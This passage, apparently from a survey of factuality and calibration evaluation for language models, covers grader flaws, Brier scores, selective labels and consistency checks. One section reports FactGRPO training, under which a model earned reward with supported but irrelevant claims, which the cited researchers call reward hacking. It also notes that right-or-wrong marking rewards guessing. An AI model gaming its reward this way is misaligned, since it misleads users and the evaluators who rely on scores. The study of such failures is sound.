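| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.582 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.624 |
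| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.101 |

No method produced a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH's biographies have the highest precision in the table, but they average three words because the method trains on short reference answers and the model learned to answer everything briefly. Its general precision is low partly because VeriScore gives zero to a response with no claims. Excluding those responses raises the figure from 0.101 to 0.781. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared after the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the scoring. FAITH's precision on biographies improved, and FactGRPO's F1 at K rose by 0.017, but the second gain was no longer significant when K changed from 20 to 23.

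This is stronger evidence against the published gains than against the methods themselves. The researchers trained each method only once, on a small model, and adjusted a limited set of added parameters. They ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of its original training steps. Longer training might have produced larger gains or worse side effects.

### A reward for irrelevant facts

Under FactGRPO's reward, a model can earn credit without answering the question. The reward's main term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A response that only admits ignorance contains no claims and gets 0. A response with a single claim gets 1/2 if that claim is supported, and one with 13 claims, all supported, gets 13/14, or about 0.93. This term therefore increases with every supported claim, even if the claim is irrelevant to the request. A language model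 also judges whether the response is good and relevant, but its approval adds at most 0.1 to the reward.

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. This response scored 0.93 on the main term. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, which scored 0.84, and a request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced a biography of the singer Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. The relevance judge gave all three responses zero.

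Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model exploits a flaw in its reward. Their data clearly show the flaw, since responses with more irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, but it is less clear whether training taught the model to exploit it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, compared with up to 46% for the other methods that wrote at length. The model averaged about 1.4 such claims per biography before any training and about 1.1 after FactGRPO training. On general requests, the average rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The average reward also hardly changed during the short training run.

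VeriScore has the same gap when it is used for testing. It credits irrelevant and repeated claims, and sometimes counts a bare song title as a supported claim. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell for every method that produced long responses, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. A developer who uses VeriScore for both training and testing would not notice these failures.

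### How much the grader's choices matter

Amatya and colleagues also regraded the same responses under different conditions. These choices changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length. For the untrained model, it fell from 0.351 to 0.140. The web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web did. FLAME and FactGRPO ranked below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. Jafari and colleagues also used Wikipedia, but with different prompts and retrieval, and measured a biography precision of only 0.080 for the same Llama model.

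None of these figures measures the share of claims that are true. With a wider search, fewer true claims go unsupported (a lower e₁), but the search also retrieves less reliable pages that may support false claims (a higher e₀). The study doesn't show which effect is larger, because nobody established which claims were true.

The choice of judge mattered for short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. With either judge, FactGRPO and FAITH made the model score much worse, so the large differences held even though many individual labels changed.

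Two smaller factors added to the uncertainty. Changing which models were compared changed K, which moved F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted exactly the same list of claims less than half the time.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim as supported, but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. VeriScore therefore tends to miss support that people can find in the same search results.

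The effect on a score could be considerable. In the untrained model's average biography, VeriScore accepted 12.0 claims and rejected 15.6, so it counted 43% as supported. If the audit's rates applied, people would find support for about 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones, or roughly 17 of the 27.6 claims (62%). This estimate is rough because the audit mixed biographies with general requests and the rates leave out claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

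The annotators judged whether the evidence supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. They were told to use only the evidence in front of them, not their own knowledge or further searches, and the analysis counted "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported. If a biography correctly stated where someone went to school but none of the ten search results mentioned it, a careful annotator and VeriScore would both have rejected the claim, and the audit would have counted their agreement as a success.

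## Calibration when some claims are never graded

An evaluator who cannot tell whether a particular claim is true can still ask how far to trust the model's confidence in general. If the model says it is "80% sure" of many claims, the evaluator can check whether about 80% of them are true. But this test covers only the claims that someone graded, so a good result does not show that the model's confidence is trustworthy on claims nobody can check. A model can also do well on the test while knowing very little.

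### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if, for every probability p it states, a share p of the claims it gives that probability are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, credit this strict requirement to the statistician Philip Dawid, who set it out in 1982 for weather forecasters. It should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

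In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish between the probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states in its answer, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, so an evaluator has to say which one a test measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked at the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

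The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The evaluator sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.72 to 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.78 to another 100, of which 70 are true. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.08 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.08. With a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the two errors cancel out. The average confidence is 0.75 and 150 of the 200 claims are true, so the ECE is zero.

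### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true. A model that assigns every claim a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, although its probabilities don't distinguish true claims from false ones. Another model assigns 0.9 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one. It separates them perfectly but is miscalibrated, because all of the claims it gives 0.9 are true and none of those it gives 0.1 are.

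The Brier score ranks these models sensibly because it measures more than calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into parts. If the evaluator groups claims by the exact probability stated,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

- *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of true claims in each group.
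- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each group and the share in the whole set. It is high when a model's numbers separate likely claims from unlikely ones.
- *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the share of true claims in the whole set. It depends on the questions, not the model.

| | Always 0.3 | 0.9 if true, 0.1 if false |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
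| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.01 |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast.

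In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong made this comparison using 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They gave six models only the question, without search or the market price. Their reference was a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes in the period. On questions that resolved after June 2025, this *base-rate forecast* had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but statistically significant improvement. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, which was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller scored 0.234, which was worse.

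The split helps explain these scores. On questions that resolved before 2025, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.023 and a resolution of 0.048. On later questions, these fell to 0.012 and 0.034. Its forecasts on newer events were better calibrated but did less to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, a loss that calibration error alone would not show.

The base-rate forecast also has an unfair advantage because it uses the exact share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. Another error favors Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", but over 40% of those Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved by its stated training cutoff of January 2026. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5. The study also did not record market prices, so it can't show how far the models' forecasts were from the crowd's.

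### The selection problem

Computing any of these measures requires knowing which claims were true. Suppose a model states 0.8 confidence in each of 1,000 claims. An evaluator can check 800 of them and finds that 640, or 80%, are true. The other 200 concern lost records, and 80 of them are true, though nobody can find this out.

| | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 800 | 640 | 80% |
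| Uncheckable | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |

The measured calibration error is zero, but the model's confidence is actually 8 percentage points too high over all 1,000 claims and 40 points too high on the 200 ungraded claims about lost records. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can conclude only that the share of true claims is between 64%, if none of the ungraded claims are true, and 84%, if all of them are.

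Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects lending, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that an evaluator cannot determine a model's average error over everyone from such data without assuming something about the missing outcomes.

One common assumption is that whether a claim gets checked depends only on features the evaluator can see. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains that, if so, the evaluator can treat the labels as missing at random and correct for the gaps. Suppose the 200 hard claims were merely expensive to check, and the evaluator paid to check 50 of them, chosen at random. If 20 were true, pooling all the checked claims would give 660 out of 850, or about 78%. But each of the 50 represents four hard claims,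 so the evaluator should count it four times, which gives (640 + 80)/1,000, the correct 72%.

The weight is one divided by a claim's chance of being checked, so the method fails when that chance is zero, as it is for the village claim. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that it is rarely reasonable to assume every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

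Selection can also make a good model look bad. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated medical model and then hid some of the outcomes. Hiding outcomes at random did not change the calibration curve. The model seemed to underestimate risk when positive outcomes were more likely to remain visible, and to overestimate risk when negative outcomes were. Weighting the visible cases recovered the true curve.

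This problem is inherent in long-range forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 25% chance of happening before 2100. Ten happen by 2050 and another 15 happen later, while the other 75 never happen but remain possible until the deadline. In 2050, only the ten forecasts that came true can be graded. The model looks badly underconfident because it gave a 25% chance to events that all happened, even though it is perfectly calibrated across the full 100.

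Models can also affect which claims get graded by declining to answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option multiple-choice questions. They scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused most on hard questions look better.

A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models tended to state 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but the stronger models were correct far more often and so were underconfident. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended. A person with internet access and one minute per question got 28% right. These questions test a model's confidence about facts it can't know, but the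 question writer knew the answers, so the results give no evidence about claims that the evaluator can't check either.

### Why calibration does not grade a single claim

Suppose the evaluator rules out any selection problem and establishes that 80% of all the claims a model states at 0.8 are true. The village claim, which the model states at 0.8, still might not have an 80% chance of being true, because it also belongs to many other groups of claims. The same model might be right on 90% of its 0.8 claims about England, but only 40% of those about attendance figures before 1700.

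Philosophers call the choice between such groups the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with a forecast that a woman, Alice, will die within 12 months. A forecaster could use the death rate for people of her age, in her town or with her medical history, and get a different answer each time. Using everything known about her would leave a group of one, which has no useful death rate. A forecaster can measure an average over a large group, but not Alice's own probability.

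Group outcomes can still show that a model is wrong, even when nobody can point to the mistaken forecasts, as when a model's forecast risks of death average 10% across a large group and 30% of the group dies. Dawid similarly argues in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that outcomes can discredit a forecaster "in the large", and that people then have every right to discount that forecaster's assessment of an individual.

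*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so users can choose one calibrated on the sets that matter to them. This works for insurers, who have death records for many groups. For the village claim, the set that matters is claims about unrecorded events, where no evaluator can measure calibration.

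### Confidence targets from a crowd

Some benchmarks give each question its own confidence target, so they don't rely on groups of questions. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions that takes its targets from the crowd. For yes-or-no questions, it replaces the outcome in the Brier score with this target, the "gold confidence", and grades the model by the squared difference between the model's confidence and the target.

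The gold confidence is not the crowd's probability. Yuan and colleagues take P, the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that actually occurred, just before the question resolved. They then calculate

gold confidence = σ(log₂(2P)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the crowd was undecided, P is 0.5, the logarithm is 0 and the target is 0.5. If the crowd was certain and right, P is 1, the logarithm is 1 and the target is σ(1), or about 0.73, which is the highest target a yes-or-no question can have.

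| Crowd's probability for the actual outcome | Gold confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 |

A model that is certain and right therefore gets an error of (1 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.07 even when the whole crowd agreed with it, while a model with a confidence of 0.73 gets an error of zero. Scoring against the crowd's own number would at least give a copy of the crowd's forecast an error of zero. A low error on FORECAST means that a model's confidence is close to a transformed crowd forecast, not that the model is calibrated.

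The targets have two other limits. The crowd's last forecast often reflects news from just before the question closed, so it can be far more confident than anyone should have been when the question opened. The formula also needs the actual outcome, so it gives no target for a claim that never resolves.

### How marking shapes confidence

Grading methods also affect what models say, because developers train and select models for high scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

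Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and announce the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and 0.9 requires 9.

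The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on SimpleQA by adding a safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not.

| Model | Accuracy, marking not explained: without → with safeguard | Score with an announced penalty of 1: without → with safeguard |
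|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would have rejected it. The safeguard raised every score under the announced penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for a mistake.

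Penalties rely on correct marks, and noisy labels can make a model abstain too often. Suppose the evaluator marks answers with the proxy from the first section, which rejects 30% of true claims and passes 10% of false ones. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.6p. At a threshold of 0.5, answering raises the expected score only if p is above about 0.67. At a threshold of 0.75, answering never raises it, because even a claim that is certainly true passes only 70% of the time. If the evaluator instead doesn't grade uncheckable claims, the penalty doesn't discourage overconfidence about them.

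Developers can also reward stated confidence directly during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes models' calibration worse. They had models state a confidence q with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, which improved both accuracy and calibration. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

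p² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. The Brier score alone would not reward choosing a likely answer, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

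### Correcting a noisy label

When the only available label is a proxy, an evaluator who knows its error rates can correct the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, look for a score that depends only on the label but equals the real score on average. Let S₁ be the Brier score that a forecast would get if the claim were true, and S₀ the score if it were false. Let A be the corrected score to give when the label is "true", and B the one to give when it is "false". As before, e₁ is the share of true claims labelled false and e₀ is the share of false claims labelled true. The corrected scores must average out correctly in both cases:

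- if the claim is true, (1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S₁;
- if the claim is false, e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S₀.

Solving the two equations gives

A = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

B = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

For a forecast of 0.8, S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64. With e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.1,

A = (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.26

B = (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.74.

An ordinary Brier score can't be negative, but here the −0.26 compensates for the times when a true claim gets the wrong label. If the claim is true, the average score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If it is false, the average score is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. Both averages match the Brier score the claim would get if it were always labeled correctly.

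The correction also restores the incentive to be honest. A forecaster who believed 0.8 did better by stating 0.58 when scored directly against this proxy, but does best by stating 0.8 under the corrected rule.

The same idea works for calibration. The evaluator replaces each label with (z − e₀)/(1 − e₁ − e₀), where z is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and averages the results. In the earlier example, 80 of the 200 uncheckable claims were true. On average, the proxy would pass 56 of these and 12 of the 120 false ones, or 34% of the total. The corrected share is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6 = 40%, which shows overconfidence that was not visible in the checkable claims. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) develops this kind of correction for several imperfect labels, using estimated error rates.

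These corrections hold only on average. We can learn almost nothing about a claim from its score of −0.26, and the average is precise only over many claims. If all the claims are true and all the forecasts are 0.8, the individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes around 2,100 claims. If the label were wrong 45% of the time for both true and false claims, it would take about 89,000. As e₁ + e₀ approaches 1, the divisor in the formulas approaches zero and the number of claims needed grows without limit.

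### Finding the error rates

The correction works if the evaluator knows the label's error rates and if the label's errors are independent of the forecast, both among true claims and among false claims. Both conditions are hard to establish when nobody can check the claims.

An evaluator might measure the proxy's error rates on checkable claims and assume they also hold for uncheckable ones. Suppose the proxy again rejects 30% of true checkable claims and passes 10% of false ones, but rejects 60% of true claims about poorly documented events because it depends on written evidence. A claim about such an event with a real probability of 0.8 then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The correction turns this into (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.4, so the rule gives its best expected score to a forecast of 0.4 and a lower one to a model that correctly reports 0.8.

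The second condition fails when the label and the model share a source of error. Suppose a popular history book contains a false story, the model gives the story a probability of 0.8 because it trained on the book, and the judge that supplies the labels trained on it too. If the judge labels such stories true 60% of the time instead of 10%, the average corrected score for these false claims is 0.6 × (−0.26) + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.14, while the real Brier score is 0.64. The correction makes the model look much better than it is on the errors it shares with its judge.

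Liu and Chen show that an evaluator can sometimes estimate graders' error rates without knowing any answers, from how often three graders agree. Suppose 60% of claims are true, and each grader independently rejects 30% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. Each grader then labels 46% of claims true, any two graders both label 29.8% true, and all three label 20.62% true. The evaluator can recover the error rates by solving the three equations for these percentages, but must also know whether more than half of the claims are true. Otherwise, the same percentages could mean that 40% of claims are true and that each grader rejects 90% of true claims and accepts 70% of false ones.

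This calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If the graders are three copies of one model that always agree, the calculation can estimate their error rates as zero, no matter how often they are wrong. It also assumes that each grader is equally likely to err on every claim, which is doubtful when some claims concern well-documented events and others concern undocumented ones.

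Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements where the answers were known, and found that scores calculated without the answers ranked people much as the true scores did. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) then used it to score people's predictions of whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The project covered about 3,000 papers, but other teams could repeat only about 100 studies with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data. Surrogate scores let the organisers award monthly prizes without waiting for those results.

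Liu and colleagues say they cannot claim much about whether the scores identified the best forecasters, because they did not have the outcomes. They found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with prices in the project's prediction market. This is weak support, because the market covered the same findings, drew on the same pool of participants and opened a week after the survey, so the forecasts and prices could share the same mistakes.

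## Logical consistency as a substitute for accuracy

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that more than 40 people attended the village meeting in 1612, and a 60% probability that more than 30 did. Any meeting with more than 40 people also had more than 30, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and an evaluator can see this without a clerk's list, another grader or an estimate of anyone's error rates. A *consistency check* looks for such conflicts among a model's answers to logically related questions.

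### What an inconsistency proves

True statements never contradict one another, so if a model's yes-or-no answers conflict, at least one of them is false. A probability is harder to prove wrong, because an event with a 30% chance may still happen. But if a model's probabilities are inconsistent, some consistent set would get a lower (better) total Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Its two Brier scores add up to 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if the event happens and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if it does not. Lowering both forecasts by 0.05 makes them consistent and reduces the totals to 0.605 and 0.405.

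The evaluator therefore knows, before the outcome, that the pair contains an avoidable error of 0.005. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, the avoidable error is d²/2. This error is a small part of the total score, and the rest depends on the outcome.

A failed consistency check also doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one percentage point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the right probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves the second forecast but moves the first, which was right, to 45%. The total squared error of the pair still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but that doesn't help someone who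 only wants the forecast for the one-point margin.

Passing a consistency check proves much less about accuracy than failing one. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A model is also consistent if it learned from a mistaken guidebook that 25 people came to the village meeting and answers every question about the attendance accordingly. A forecaster can even pass many checks without any opinions, by answering 50% to everything. Its probabilities for an event and its negation then always add up to 100%, and it always gives the same answer to two wordings of the same question.

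### Measuring inconsistency in money

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2023 study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, which found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. The earlier study used a different scale for each check, so its scores were hard to combine. Most of the scales also measured only the size of the gap. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation scored the same as 0.89 and 0.01, because each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1.

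The newer method works in four steps:

1. Start with one or more forecasting questions, such as whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then.
2. Have a language model write related questions, such as whether both events will happen, and have another check that the logical relation holds.
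3. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
4. Treat the answers as market prices, and calculate how much an *arbitrageur*, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could be sure of winning.

A bookmaker who never changed inconsistent odds could lose an unlimited amount, so Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from x to y receives ln(y/x) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)) dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

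Suppose the model gives a to an event and b to its negation, and the trader moves these prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p. The trader's total profit is

- ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) if the event happens;
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b) if it does not.

Raising p increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the trader can guarantee the most by choosing the p that makes the two equal. The guaranteed profit, or *violation*, is then

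V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots sum to √0.2 + √0.3 ≈ 0.995, so V ≈ 0.01. The trader moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551 and earns one cent whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is at least this large, which allows for small random differences between answers.

For 0.89 and 0.01, the violation is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The forecast of 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, but the direct forecast of that chance is 1%. A gap of ten percentage points is a much more serious disagreement near 0 or 1 than near the middle of the range.

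### How closely consistency tracked accuracy

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, which newer models have since overtaken. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model had mostly written from news articles. The outcomes were known, so they could compare each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score.

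In the table, P(A) is the forecaster's probability for event A. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The third column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass.

| Check | Requirement | Always 50% | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
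| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
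| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails correlated most strongly with accuracy on the news questions, and two of them also correlated most strongly on the platform questions. This may be because a forecaster can pass the negation check by subtracting its first answer from 100%, but needs some view of how two events are connected to pass the conditional check. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

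The 0.92 correlation is the highest of the twenty for single checks, and it comes from fewer than 15 forecasters, some of which were the same model with different instructions. More capable models may also just be better at both forecasting and consistency. Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test that involves no forecasting. Those correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only a little lower than the correlations for all ten checks combined.

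Andrews and Sarkar ran a later test on 15 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within one of four ranges, or within some combination of them. They asked the 14 resulting questions for each share and date in separate conversations. They then searched the answers together for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that wins whatever happens, and measured the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

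In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. Someone who bet at those odds on each range and against the combination, with each winning bet paying out a third of a dollar, would be sure of a 1.1 cent profit.

Ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models also differed much more clearly in profit than in Brier score. Profits ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and 32 in Brier score.

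Some of this agreement is built in, because the Brier scores covered the same related questions, and answering them inconsistently always adds avoidable error. Some models' training data may also have included the test period, which could have improved their accuracy. The test used only share returns, so the ranking might differ for questions about politics or history.

The way an evaluator asks the questions also affects how consistent the answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one message, the inconsistency of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B almost disappeared. It rose sharply when they asked the questions separately and added a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Even a comment about having had coffee that morning made the answers less consistent. Some consistency checks are also easy for current models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models did very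 well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of outcomes in which each implies the next.

### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

Correcting inconsistent forecasts can make them less accurate, even if inconsistency always adds some error. Paleka and colleagues tested such a correction on GPT-4o mini. Their program asks the model about an event and its negation, works out the consistent prices that the arbitrageur would choose, and uses these as the new forecasts. Four rounds of correction reduced the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 9%. But the Brier score on news questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round and was 0.201 after four. The average violation of the conditional check also more than doubled.

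Correcting with the expected-evidence check worked better. One round lowered the Brier score to 0.172 and reduced the average violation on all ten checks. Correcting with paraphrases also helped slightly. Because the results depended so much on the check, Paleka and colleagues concluded that their method did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

In the earlier calculation, a consistent pair of forecasts always had a better total score across the event and its negation. That guarantee does not rule out the failure with negation, because the researchers graded only the original questions. If a model understands the negated wording less well, combining the two answers can make the original forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues found such a difference in a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on their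 negations, although a consistent forecaster would get the same score on both.

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting this forecaster on 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. For each question, a language model generated roughly six related ones. They then trained a smaller model on resolved questions to read all the forecasts in a group and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, then revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised inconsistency. The table shows changes from the uncorrected forecasts. Violations are cases where the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes do not add up to 100%.

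| Correction | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

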